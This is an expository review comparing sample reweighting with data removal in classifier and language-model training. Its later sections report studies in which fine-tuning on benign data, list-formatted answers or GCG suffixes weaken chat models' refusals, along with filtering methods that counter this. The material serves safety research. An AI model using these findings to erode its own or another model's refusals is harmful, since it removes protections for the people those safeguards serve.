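Language model pretraining differs from the classifier theory in two ways. The data contains conflicting continuations, and the model sees most text about once.

Suppose a context c, such as a question, appears in documents from several sources. Source s contains it nₛ times, has a weight of wₛ, and follows it with continuation x a fraction qₛ(x) of the time. The weighted count of x is then

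N(x) = Σ wₛ · nₛ · qₛ(x)

If the model gives x a probability of p(x), the total weighted loss at this context is −Σ N(x) · log p(x), summed over all continuations. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the loss is lowest when N(x)/p(x) is the same for every x. Otherwise, moving a little probability to a continuation with a higher ratio would reduce the loss. The best prediction is therefore

p(x | c) = Σ wₛ · nₛ · qₛ(x) / Σ wₛ · nₛ

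The best prediction is a weighted mixture of the continuations in the sources. Suppose that 90 documents contain a harmful request followed by a helpful answer, and 10 contain the same request followed by a refusal. With equal weights, the best prediction gives refusal a probability of 10%. If each refusal has a weight of 9, refusals count for 90 out of 180, and the probability rises to 50%. A weight of 81 raises it to 90%, and a weight of 891 raises it to 99%.

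Here, a tiny weight has nearly the same effect as removal however long training lasts, unlike in the two-point example. Giving the 90 helpful answers a weight of 0.001 raises the optimal refusal rate to 99.1%, and removing them raises it to 100%. Removing 80 of the 90 at random gives 50%, the same rate as giving the refusals a weight of 9.

The formula describes the best prediction for a whole distribution of text. In any finite dataset, most long passages appear only once, with a single continuation. A model that memorized the dataset could give each of these continuations a probability of 1, and the weights would cancel out. Training for a single pass over the data greatly reduces this problem, because the model predicts each text before training on it. Memorizing a passage that never recurs doesn't improve later predictions, so training pushes the model toward predictions that work for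 new text from the same weighted mixture.

Experiments on regularization suggest that training for one pass over the data differs from training for many, because repetition causes overfitting that a single pass largely avoids. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) tested weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly at each step to limit overfitting. For standard language models, weight decay brought no benefit in one pass over 96 billion tokens, but removing it in 96 passes over one billion tokens made predictions on new text much worse. The experiment didn't involve sample weights.

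Pretraining data also contains some hidden repetition. Wu cites findings that 3–14% of the tokens in large web datasets appear nearly verbatim in more than one document. If a passage recurs often enough for the model to memorize it, the passage's sample weight should matter less.

### When the context reveals the source

In the mixture formula, giving refusals a weight of 9 multiplies the odds of a refusal by 9 in every context. The odds stay at zero if they were zero before weighting, as they are when the context shows that the text comes from a source that never refuses.

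Suppose that 80 of the 90 documents with helpful answers start with the name of a certain web forum, and only one of the 10 with refusals does. A model that takes the name into account has a different optimal refusal rate in each context:

| What the model sees | Helpful answers | Refusals | Optimal refusal rate, equal weights | Optimal refusal rate, refusals weighted by 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
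| The request alone | 90 | 10 | 10% | 50% |
| Forum name and request | 80 | 1 | 1% | 10% |
| Request without the forum name | 10 | 9 | 47% | 89% |
| A clear sign of a source that never refuses | 90 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The first row describes a dataset with no clue, the middle rows describe the dataset with the forum name, and the last row describes a dataset with a perfect clue. The last row is an example of Shimodaira's warning that weights can have no effect. A smaller model might miss the clue and blend the contexts together, so weights would affect it more.

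Reweighting may therefore change a model's answers to plain requests but not to requests that resemble the harmful source. Someone who writes in the style of the forum might still get the forum's answer. Removing the forum's documents would remove the evidence that such a request leads to a helpful answer, so the model's response would depend on how it generalizes from other text. Weights should also tend to matter more near the start of a document, before the text reveals much about its source.

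### Weighting experiments on language models

Weights can make a large difference in pretraining. In *Beyond Data Schedule*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the same 30 billion tokens, seven parts general knowledge to one part mathematics, and changed only the weights on the loss. Doubling the relative weight on mathematics raised the score on GSM8K, a test of school math problems, from 27.7% to 38.6%. The score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also rose slightly, from 31.4% to 32.3%.

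An algorithm then set the weights during training, giving each kind of text a weight inversely proportional to the square root of its current loss. On a mixture that also included code, this raised scores on five benchmarks by an average of 5.9 percentage points with 120 billion tokens and 7.8 points with 240 billion. The benefit grew with longer training, but each result comes from a single run.

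The mixture formula doesn't fully explain these gains. A math problem is easy to tell from an encyclopedia article, so the best predictions for each should hardly depend on the weights. Li and colleagues instead treat the weights as separate learning rates for the two kinds of text. In their model, the same parameters are ideal for both kinds, and the weights affect how close training gets to them in a limited number of noisy steps. The gains therefore look more like an effect of limited training than a change in the best possible model. They could shrink with enough further training, but they showed no sign of this at 240 billion tokens.

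Weights can also limit what a model forgets in fine-tuning. *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues, 2025) introduced FLOW, which favors examples that the pretrained model already predicts well. Each example gets a weight of exp(−ℓ/τ), where ℓ is the pretrained model's loss on it and τ is the median of these losses. The weight is close to 1 for an example with a loss near zero, 0.37 at the median loss, and 0.14 at twice the median. *DataFlex* describes a method by Sow and colleagues that instead aims to speed up learning by giving larger weights to examples with higher loss.

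Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned Google's Gemma 2 2B on 395,000 math examples. With ordinary fine-tuning, its score on a programming test fell from 28.4% to 16.8%, but with FLOW it fell only to 26.8%. Its score on GSM8K, a math test, was slightly lower with FLOW (62.6%) than with ordinary fine-tuning (63.4%). Meta's Llama 3.2 3B showed a similar pattern.

The theory of FLOW for linear models again points to a change in the speed of learning. FLOW slows learning in one direction, so the model stays close to its pretrained parameters for longer. A developer can choose τ to make learning in that direction as slow as desired, but with enough steps the model still reaches the same end point as ordinary fine-tuning.

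Neither study measured refusals or harmful behavior. Li and colleagues say that their results are not evidence of improved safety, and that they did not test how reweighting changes the influence of harmful content in the training data. Sanyal and colleagues measured forgetting and performance on the new task. A method that preserves programming skill might also preserve refusals learned earlier, or an unwanted tendency that the fine-tuning was meant to remove.

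### Fine-tuning as an intermediate case

Because fine-tuning datasets are small, the model often sees each example several times. The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), for instance, describes fine-tuning a model for three passes, with each example weighted between 0 and 1 by its quality. A large model could eventually fit such a dataset almost perfectly, but three passes may not be enough.

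A simple calculation shows how the effect of a weight changes with the number of passes. Suppose a model starts with a 5% chance of refusing a certain harmful request, and the training data contains a refusal to it. Let m be the log-odds of refusal, which start at −3. Ignore all other examples, and suppose that training raises m at a rate of w/(1 + e^m) per pass, which is the slope of the weighted cross-entropy loss. The chance of refusal then develops as follows:

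| Passes | Weight of 1 | Weight of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 | 11% | 82% |
| 3 | 37% | 95% |
| 30 | 96% | 99.6% |

In this calculation, a weight of 9 is equivalent to nine times as much training on the example. The weight makes a very large difference after one pass and a small one after 30. In a real model, examples share parameters, so their effects can reinforce or oppose each other, and how fast the model fits them depends on the learning rate. The number of passes alone therefore doesn't show how much of a weight's effect is left. The model's fit to the examples with the smallest weights is a better guide.

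A weight that works well in a short fine-tuning run may therefore do little in a longer one. The exception is when identically worded copies of a request appear with both an answer and a refusal. The mixture formula then applies however many passes the model makes over the data. If the wording differs even slightly, a large enough model can learn to answer one version and refuse the other, and the weights can again lose their effect.

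## Experiments on image and text classifiers

The theorems describe the limit that training approaches, but ordinary networks may stop training long before they reach it. Byrd and Lipton measured how long sample weights keep their effect in practice. In later experiments with long training, removing examples had a more lasting effect than weighting them, with some exceptions.

### Cats, dogs and paraphrases

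Byrd and Lipton trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 small photographs of each from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They tried 17 weightings, from 256:1 in favor of cats to 256:1 in favor of dogs, with nine random starting points for each. They trained every network for 1,000 passes over the data.

Early in training, networks trained with a heavier weight on dogs labeled a larger share of new images "dog". The differences then shrank, and after 1,000 passes through the training data, the share had no clear relationship to the weights. The same happened with pictures of trucks, frogs and other things that were neither cats nor dogs, so the networks seem to have learned similar boundaries even far from their training data.

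In Byrd and Lipton's experiment, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label for an average test image. Networks trained with the same weighting but different starting points agreed 78% of the time, which suggests that the weighting mattered no more than chance. The comparison is a little unfair because the 82% was calculated after taking a majority vote among the nine networks for each weighting, which averages out some of the chance differences.

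When Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the labels in each class, the importance weights still had little effect, because the network could memorize the wrong labels along with the right ones. No two photographs are identical, so the network never had to fit conflicting labels to the same image.

An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored part of the weights' effect, but dropout, which here randomly switched off half the units during training, did not. Byrd and Lipton's explanation is that the parameters must grow without limit to reach the maximum-margin separator, and the L2 penalty prevents this growth while dropout doesn't. For unclear reasons, weights also kept some effect in a network with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, but lost it without batch normalization.

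If a developer relies on an L2 penalty to make weights work, the effect of a 9:1 weight depends on the strength of the penalty, and there is no obvious rule for choosing the two together.

For text, Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, an early language model from Google, to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. With the more extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle and began to converge only long after the model had fitted every training example. The effect of the weights did fade, but a normal fine-tuning run of three or four passes would have ended while it was still present.

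Removing examples had a more lasting effect. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the networks assigned more images of every kind, including pure noise, to the other class. Raising the weight on the reduced class did not restore the balance. This experiment shows that removal can unbalance a model in a way that weights can't undo, but not that removal can fix a model that is already unbalanced.

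### Memorizing the exceptions

Sagawa and colleagues tested removal as a fix, on data with spurious correlations. A spurious correlation is a pattern that predicts the right label for most of the training data but has no real connection to it. They used two image datasets that have since become standard:

- Waterbirds consists of photographs of birds pasted onto new backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and about 95% of the birds appear on the matching background. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.
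- CelebA consists of photographs of celebrities, and the task is to tell whether someone is blond. Of 162,770 training images, 1,387 show blond men, compared with 22,880 that show blond women.

A network can do well on average by using the background to classify birds or a person's gender to classify hair color, but it will then fail on waterbirds in a forest and on blond men.

Sagawa and colleagues weighted each group by the inverse of its size and trained models of different sizes. On CelebA, the smallest network could not fit all the training data and had a worst-group test error of 25.6%. As the networks grew, training error fell to zero and average test error improved, but worst-group test error rose to more than 60%. On Waterbirds, the best small model had a worst-group error of 26.6%, while no model that fitted all the data got below 42.4%.

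They then randomly removed images from every group until each was as small as the smallest, which left 3.4% of CelebA and 4.6% of Waterbirds. With this subsampling, larger models did better on the worst group. The results on CelebA were:

| Model and training method | Average test error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|
| Large, no weights | 4.6% | Above 50% |
| Large, reweighted | Below 11.3% | Above 60% |
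| Smallest, reweighted | 11.3% | 25.6% |
| Large, subsampled | 11.1% | 15.1% |

The large subsampled model, trained on only 3.4% of the data, matched the small reweighted model's average error and had lower error on the worst group. But its average error was more than twice that of a large model trained on all the data without reweighting.

Sagawa and colleagues explain these results by memorization. The large networks labeled every blond man in the training set correctly but got most new ones wrong. This fits the researchers' theory that training favors the solution that requires the least memorization. A network that predicts hair color from gender has few exceptions to memorize, unless subsampling makes those exceptions as common as the other examples.

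Simulations supported this account. In artificial data where 90% of examples followed a misleading cue, large reweighted models had a worst-group error of about 55%, against 28.5% for the best small one. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced the cue with noise, or made the groups equal in size, large models did best. Large models did worse only when the majority group was large and the cue was less noisy than the real signal. Sagawa and colleagues caution that real photographs may differ. For example, a network might rely on the background because it is simpler to recognize than the bird, even if it isn't less noisy.

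Regularization again made reweighting more effective. With an L2 penalty 1,000 times the default, large reweighted networks no longer fit all their training data, and they did much better on the worst group. However, their average error rose, and a small model still had the best worst-group result on CelebA.

### Four benchmarks and careful tuning

Reweighting might have done better in these comparisons with other training settings. In *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) tried 50 random combinations of settings for each method on each dataset, and ran each combination five times. They also added two text datasets. In CivilComments, the task is to spot toxic online comments, and toxicity is correlated with mentions of groups such as women or Muslims. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another,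 follows from it, or does neither, and words like "never" are correlated with contradiction.

Their version of reweighting is upsampling by repetition, which draws examples from small groups more often.

With the best settings, reweighting and subsampling by group were almost equally good. Idrissi and colleagues then considered only runs with weak weight decay and no early stopping. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over the four datasets:

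| Method | Best settings | Weak weight decay, no early stopping | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 73.5% | 64.1% | 9.4 |
| Group reweighting | 78.4% | 66.4% | 12.0 |
| Group DRO | 80.5% | 70.2% | 10.3 |
| Group subsampling | 78.8% | 77.3% | 1.5 |
| Class reweighting | 76.2% | 69.7% | 6.5 |
| Class subsampling | 69.6% | 61.1% | 8.5 |

Group reweighting lost 12 points between the best settings and the long, weakly regularized runs, but plain training also lost 9.4, so most of that loss may have nothing to do with the weights. With the best settings, group reweighting and group subsampling both beat plain training by about five points. In the long runs, reweighting's lead fell to about two points, while subsampling's grew to about 13.

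The best reweighted runs also tended to stop early. On Waterbirds, the best one stopped after three of a possible 360 passes through the training data, compared with about 175 for subsampling.

Idrissi and colleagues point out that early-stopped reweighting is itself a kind of subsampling. Their method draws examples at random and puts each one back, so some come up repeatedly and others not at all. If a group has N examples, the expected share that the model has seen after k draws from that group is

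1 − (1 − 1/N)^k

On CelebA, each of the four groups gets a quarter of the draws. In one pass, the model sees each image of a blond man about 29 times on average, but sees only about 44% of the images of people who are not blond. If training stopped there, the model would have learned from a random subset of the majority, much as with subsampling.

Idrissi and colleagues say this 44% figure is for a run of three passes. But with the group sizes they report, the formula gives 44% after one pass and about 83% after three. The resemblance to subsampling is therefore weaker than they suggest, and it fades as training continues.

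### Exceptions to the advantage of subsampling

Subsampling by class instead of by group did worse on average than plain training. On CivilComments, its worst-group accuracy was 51.2%, compared with 61.3% for plain training. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that randomly removing examples from a large class can eliminate most of a rare group within it.

*The Group Robustness is in the Details* (LaBonte, Hill and colleagues, 2024) found that class subsampling, which cuts the larger class to the size of the smaller one, can raise or lower worst-group accuracy depending on which class contains the rare group. In Waterbirds, landbirds are the larger class, and only 184 of them appear on water. Subsampling leaves about 56 of these, and worst-group accuracy falls. In CelebA, the rare group is blond men, who belong to the smaller class, so subsampling keeps all of them and worst-group accuracy improves.

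LaBonte and colleagues combined the two methods by removing part of the larger class, then sampling the smaller class more often to make up the remaining difference. This beat either method alone on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but not on CelebA.

The other exception was MultiNLI. Group DRO, which changes the weights during training, reached 78.0% there, compared with 69.6% for group reweighting and 68.9% for group subsampling. Only about 7% of the training examples contain one of the negation words, so relying on them helps a model little. But balancing the groups by subsampling leaves less than 5% of the data. Idrissi and colleagues think the lost data cancels out the benefit of removing such a weak spurious correlation.

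LaBonte and colleagues also revised Sagawa and colleagues' finding that larger models do worse. They fine-tuned pretrained models with 3.4 million to 101 million parameters and found that larger ones generally did better on the worst group when a suitable balancing method was used. With no balancing or the wrong method, larger models did no better or did worse. Adding parameters therefore does not inevitably harm performance on the worst group.

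### Is the maximum margin to blame?

In long training runs by LaBonte and colleagues, class weighting and class upsampling both raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments at first, but it then collapsed to about the level reached with no balancing. The theory predicts this collapse, but the cause may be different. LaBonte and colleagues suspect that the model overfits, memorizing the few photographs of blond men because it sees each one dozens of times or because they carry very large weights.

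Work on last-layer retraining helps distinguish between the two explanations. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network normally, then retrained only its last layer on a small set of new examples with groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, while average accuracy fell by about four points on each.

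The network had already learned to recognize the birds, but its last layer relied too much on the background. When Kirichenko and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain gray, the network's worst-group accuracy was about 94% without retraining.

The starting figure of 46.9% on CelebA makes the improvement look larger than it might otherwise. Idrissi and colleagues got 79.7% from plain training with the same type of network, probably because they chose the settings and stopping point by worst-group accuracy.

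The last layer is a linear classifier, so the maximum-margin theorem should apply to it most directly. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) compared the retrained layer with the maximum-margin separator on three datasets. The layer had not converged to the separator even after ten times the usual number of training steps. So when reweighting fails in practice, it is probably not because training has reached the limit that the theorem describes.

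Hill and colleagues found that retraining a model's last layer helps mainly because the new data is better balanced. They varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the majority groups, both in the original training data and in the retraining data. Retraining generally improved worst-group accuracy only when the retraining data was more balanced than the original data.

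Weights work better for retraining the last layer than for training the whole network. On CelebA, class weighting did badly when Hill and colleagues used it to train the whole network, but retraining only the last layer with any of the class-balancing methods brought worst-group accuracy back to about the level of the best fully trained network. The choice of method mattered more when balancing by group. On the same dataset, retraining the last layer on a subsample consistently beat retraining it with weights or upsampling.

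Reweighting can also seem to fail when the weights are simply too small, as the formula in *Thumb on the Scale* implies. For a last layer trained on 20 CelebA images to recognize straight hair, the formula gives a weight of about 5.3 instead of the usual 3.8. The larger weight produced a much lower error on the class that the model handled worse.

### Differences from language models

These experiments don't show whether reweighting or removal works better for the safety of large language models. The classifiers chose between two or three labels, and every test example had one right answer. A language model chooses among many thousands of tokens at each step and can fully or partly refuse a request in many ways. The classifiers were also tiny by current standards.

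The researchers knew which group each example belonged to. Even methods that trained without group labels used them to choose the best settings. When Idrissi and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A developer looking for the training examples that make a model less safe has no such labels and may not know which groups matter.

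Training also lasted far longer than it usually does for language models, which typically make one pass over the data in pretraining and a few in fine-tuning. The cat and dog experiment used 1,000 passes, and Idrissi and colleagues allowed 60 on CelebA. LaBonte and colleagues found that BERT never fitted all of MultiNLI at any model size they tried. Yet when Hill and colleagues weighted the groups in MultiNLI equally, worst-group accuracy collapsed during training, so weighting may fail even when the model doesn't fit the training data perfectly.

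The classifier experiments didn't test removing data because of its content, which is perhaps their most important difference from safety filtering. Subsampling deletes random examples from a large group to change the proportions. A safety filter deletes text because of what it says, often to keep a model from learning that content at all.

These experiments give reason for caution in using a model's behavior to judge what it has learned. In one version of Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues put every training bird on its matching background, so the network could have classified the training images by background alone. Its worst-group accuracy was 38.4% on ordinary test images but 94% on gray backgrounds. The network had learned to recognize the birds, though this was hard to tell from its answers on ordinary images.

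## Fine-tuning experiments that remove examples which weaken refusals

Fine-tuning a model on harmless data can make it more willing to answer harmful requests. Some examples seem to weaken refusals far more than others, so a developer can try to find and remove them before training. Researchers choose which examples to remove by predicting how each one will change the model, whereas most of the classifier experiments deleted examples at random.

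### How ordinary data weakens refusals

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two chat models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama 2 7B, on Alpaca and Dolly, two public collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful requests covering 11 kinds of use that OpenAI or Meta prohibits. GPT-4 scored each reply from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and a request counted as a successful attack if the reply scored 5.

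Fine-tuning for one pass over Alpaca raised the attack success rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. One pass over Dolly raised it from 4.5% to 23.9% and from 0.6% to 12.1%, respectively. Five passes over just 10 openly harmful examples raised the rates much further, to 88.8% and 50.0% for the two models. A well-meaning customer would never upload such examples but might easily fine-tune on a dataset like Alpaca.

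Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, but more passes over Alpaca did not always do so. Qi and colleagues suggest that an overfitted model also gets worse at answering harmful requests. A falling attack success rate late in training can therefore mean that the model has lost ability rather than gone back to refusing.

### Scoring examples by their gradients

In *What is in Your Safe Data?*, He, Xia and Henderson (2024) looked for the examples in Alpaca and Dolly that weaken refusals. They first used keywords to remove openly harmful examples and examples that teach refusals. They then scored the remaining examples by their gradients.

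An example's gradient, g, lists how much its loss would change with each parameter, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. If a model takes one small training step of size η on example z, its loss on another example z′ falls by approximately

η · g(z)·g(z′)

The dot between the gradients means multiplying their matching entries and adding up the results. If the total is positive, training on z also makes the model more likely to produce z′. For example, training on a recipe can make the model more likely to write a guide to picking locks, even though the two texts have little in common.

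As a reference, He and colleagues took ten requests about illegal activities and paired each with a harmful answer and with refusals. They averaged the gradients of the harmful answers and of the refusals, and scored each training example by

score(z) = g(z)·g_harm − g(z)·g_safe

A high score means that training on z should make the model more likely to answer harmful requests rather than refuse them. The gradients cover only the first ten tokens of each answer, because the opening words usually show whether the model is refusing.

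The subtraction turned out to be essential. Suppose one example has a similarity of 0.30 to the harmful answers and 0.28 to the refusals, perhaps just because all of them are fluent replies. Another has similarities of 0.10 and −0.10. Similarity to harmful answers alone would rank the first example as more dangerous, even though it hardly favors answering over refusing. Subtracting gives 0.02 for the first and 0.20 for the second, so the second ranks higher.

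When He and colleagues ranked Alpaca examples without the subtraction, the 100 lowest-ranked examples raised the attack success rate to 53.1%, compared with 46.6% for the 100 highest-ranked. With the subtraction, the attack success rate was 3.8% for the lowest-ranked examples and 66.5% for the highest-ranked.

They also tried representation matching, which takes less compute. It picks the training examples for which the model's internal state at the last token of the answer is most similar to its state for a harmful example.

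### A hundred harmless examples

He and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on different sets of 100 examples. Before fine-tuning, the model answered none of their test requests. They made five passes over each set and averaged the results of five runs. For comparison, they made one pass over each full dataset.

| Training data | Attack success rate, Alpaca | Attack success rate, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
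| 100 random examples | 13.0% | 8.2% |
| 100 chosen by representation matching | 71.0% | 31.8% |
| 100 with the highest gradient scores | 66.5% | 53.3% |
| 100 with the lowest gradient scores | 3.8% | 17.5% |
| Full dataset | 34.6% | 44.8% |

Fine-tuning on 100 openly harmful examples gave 65.8%, so the most damaging Alpaca examples weakened refusals about as much.

Many of the high-scoring examples were lists or math problems. To test whether the format itself weakened refusals, He and colleagues took random Alpaca examples and rewrote the answers as lists, for instance by putting "1." at the start. The attack success rate rose from 13.0% to 55.5%. Since the content hardly changed, the format must account for most of the increase. The researchers suggest that safety training mainly affects the first few words of a reply, so a model that has learned to open with "1." is less likely to open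 with an apology.

These results show that fine-tuning on a small part of a dataset is enough to weaken refusals. They don't show that the rest is safe, because He and colleagues never trained a model on Alpaca or Dolly with only the riskiest examples removed. The evidence from the lowest-scoring examples is mixed, since those from Alpaca did little damage but those from Dolly did twice as much as random ones.

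Fine-tuning on low-scoring examples may also improve task performance less. After fine-tuning on the 100 lowest-scoring GSM8K math problems, the attack success rate was 19.4%, compared with 41.0% for random ones. But the model's math accuracy rose only from 18.4% to 19.2%, compared with 21.0% for random ones. Results varied by more than a percentage point between runs, so the difference in accuracy may be due to chance.

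### Scoring by internal representations

Computing a gradient for every example is slow. Two later methods instead use activations, the numbers each layer of a model computes as it processes text.

Li, Li and colleagues (2025) introduced LARF in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*. The method first finds the layer that most affects refusals. To do this, they scaled each layer's parameters up and down by 10% or 20% and counted how many of 110 requests the model refused. The requests were harmless but sounded dangerous, such as ones about how to "kill time". In Llama 3 8B, scaling the 13th layer changed the number of refusals the most. LARF then scores a training example by how similar its activations at that layer are to those of harmful answers, minus how similar they are to those of refusals. This works like the gradient score, but with activations instead of gradients.

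*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) averages a model's activations over harmful answers to 100 harmful requests, then over refusals. The difference between the two averages is a direction that represents compliance. DataShield measures how far the answer in a training example lies along this direction compared with the model's own answer to the same prompt. A large gap means that training on the example would make the model more compliant. Because generating the model's own answers would take too long, DataShield uses the activations at the end of the prompt instead.

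Zhang and colleagues also used this direction to study what benign fine-tuning changes. After fine-tuning, Llama 3's activations on harmful requests had shifted strongly toward compliance but were still clearly different from those on harmless requests. The model therefore seems to detect harmful requests as well as before but answer them anyway.

DataShield's scores sharply separate dangerous examples from safe ones. Zhang and colleagues tested Llama 3 on DirectHarm4, a set of harmful requests, before and after fine-tuning it on 1,000 examples from Dolly. The attack success rate was 12.75% before fine-tuning. It rose to 37% with random examples and to 91% with the highest-scoring ones, but fell to 2% with the lowest-scoring ones.

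A developer couldn't just keep the lowest-scoring examples, though, because they were mostly short answers to narrow tasks, such as classification or finding a fact in a paragraph. The highest-scoring examples were more often brainstorming and open-ended questions, which many customers want a chatbot to handle well. Zhang and colleagues also didn't measure over-refusal, so part of the improvement could come from the model refusing too much.

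### Removing the riskiest fifth

In a more practical test, Zhang and colleagues took 10,000 random examples from each dataset, removed the 20% with the highest DataShield scores, and fine-tuned on the rest for three epochs. The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4. The last column shows the part of the increase from fine-tuning that filtering prevented.

| Model and data | Before fine-tuning | No filtering | Riskiest 20% removed | Share of increase prevented |
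|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.5% | 61.75% | 26.75% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11% | 61.75% | 32.5% | 58% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11% | 80.5% | 47% | 48% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Dolly | 9.5% | 78.5% | 51.25% | 39% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 79% | 60% | 29% |

The filter helped all six models, but only one ended up close to its original level of safety. Llama 3 still answered 60% of harmful requests after training on filtered Dolly data, nearly five times as many as before fine-tuning. Most of the damage from Dolly came from examples that the filter kept.

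Zhang and colleagues didn't report a control that removed a random 20% of the examples. However, removing the 20% that an older gradient method ranked as riskiest only lowered the rate for Llama 3.1 on Alpaca from 61.75% to 58.25%, so the DataShield version probably wasn't safer just because it had less data. A bigger worry is that some results for Llama 3 on Dolly match those for Qwen on Dolly to the last digit on three different tests, which suggests a copying error. One of the repeated results is Qwen's unfiltered figure of 78.5%.

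LARF had smaller effects on specialized data. Li and colleagues took 10,000 examples each of coding, medical questions and math, and removed the riskiest 2,000 from each set. Compared with a random baseline, the attack success rate on DirectHarm4 fell by zero to six points across three models. The largest drops were on coding data, from 28% to 22% for Llama 3 and from 37.5% to 31.5% for Qwen2.5. On math data, the drop was less than one point for every model.

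Li and colleagues also tested three larger models on the medical data. The rate fell from 56.5% to 55.75% for a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters and from 36.5% to 36% for a Qwen2.5 model with 32 billion. Only a Qwen2.5 model with 72 billion improved much, from 26.25% to 20.25%. The researchers acknowledge that filtering data cannot fully prevent the loss of safety, and recommend combining it with safer training methods.

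### SafeTulu: filtering a full training set

Alpaca and Dolly are small compared with the datasets used to turn a pretrained model into an assistant. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) applied gradient scoring to Tulu 3, a public collection of 939,343 examples that includes conversations, math, code and refusals.

They made this affordable in three ways. First, they computed the gradients with a very small model, Qwen 3 0.6B. Second, they used only its last four blocks of layers, which avoids most of the work of computing a gradient. Third, they compressed the gradient of each layer into a table of 32 by 32 numbers, then approximated the table by multiplying two lists of 32 numbers, u and v. This leaves 64 numbers to store instead of 1,024. The similarity between two examples is then

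Σ (u·u′)(v·v′)

summed over the layers. Scoring the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 chips.

The reference set was 43,469 unsafe answers from SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. Reddy and colleagues clustered these answers and scored each training example in Tulu 3 by its similarity to the nearest cluster. They then removed the highest-scoring 20%, about 188,000 examples, and called the remaining data SafeTulu.

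This score doesn't subtract similarity to refusals, although He and colleagues had found that ranking without the subtraction was misleading. SafeTulu still beat their two-sided score in a direct comparison. The clusters may help, since a single average over many kinds of harm can blur the differences between them. It may also help that SafeTulu's scores use the whole text, not just the first ten tokens of the answer. Reddy and colleagues didn't test these explanations separately.

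They trained each model three times with different random seeds on each version of the data. Their main test was GCG, a standard attack that adds a string of characters to a harmful request and keeps adjusting it to make the model comply. The attack success rates were:

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7% | 38.0% | 48.3% | 11.7% |
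| Random 20% removed | 52.0% | 40.0% | 48.0% | 9.7% |
| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3% | 39.0% | 46.3% | 8.7% |
| 20% removed by the score of He and colleagues | 46.3% | 35.3% | 49.0% | 9.3% |
| SafeTulu | 37.0% | 30.3% | 41.3% | 7.0% |

Reddy and colleagues describe the improvement as "up to 22%", which is the relative drop for Qwen, whose rate fell by about 11 percentage points from 47.7%. The rate fell by about 8 points for Llama 3.2 and 7 for Olmo. These drops are much larger than the variation between runs. Removing examples at random didn't help any of the three small models, so the benefit comes from which examples the filter removed.

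The result for the 8B model is weaker. Its rate fell by only 4.7 points (40% in relative terms), and removing examples at random lowered it by 2 points. The remaining 2.7-point difference is still about three times its standard error.

The SafeTulu models were safer than the others and did about as well on tests of general knowledge, math, coding and medicine. They didn't become safer by refusing more harmless requests, since over-refusal stayed at about 65% for Qwen and fell from 71% to 67% for Llama 3.2. These rates were high to begin with, however.

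Reddy and colleagues don't report how safe the models were before fine-tuning. Because Tulu 3 contains many refusals, training on it may have made some of the models safer. The experiment therefore shows that SafeTulu is a better training set than Tulu 3, but not how much of the damage from benign fine-tuning SafeTulu prevents.

### Content judges compared with gradient scores

In this comparison, another language model, Qwen 3 8B, rated every example in Tulu 3 from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Removing the 20% with the worst ratings barely changed how often attacks on the small models succeeded. Reddy and colleagues conclude that the examples that weaken refusals look harmless when judged by content alone.

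A simpler explanation for part of this result is that the judge ran out of unsafe examples. When examples had the same rating, a random draw decided which ones to remove. The judge removed between 15.4% and 15.7% of each of seven parts of the data, including math, coding and science. We would expect such similar figures if nearly all these examples had the same low rating and the draw chose among them. In that case, the judge gave only about 5% of Tulu 3 a worse rating, and nearly three quarters of its removals were random.

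Results for other removal fractions fit this explanation. Reddy and colleagues tested them on Llama 3.2 1B with the same attack:

| Share of data removed | Judge | Gradient score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.0% | 38.0% |
| 5% | 36.3% | 35.0% |
| 10% | 35.0% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 43.0% | 39.0% |

The two methods did about equally well when removing up to 10% of the examples, given that each figure has a standard error of one to two points. The gradient score did better only at 20%, so its advantage seems to be that it can identify more examples worth removing.

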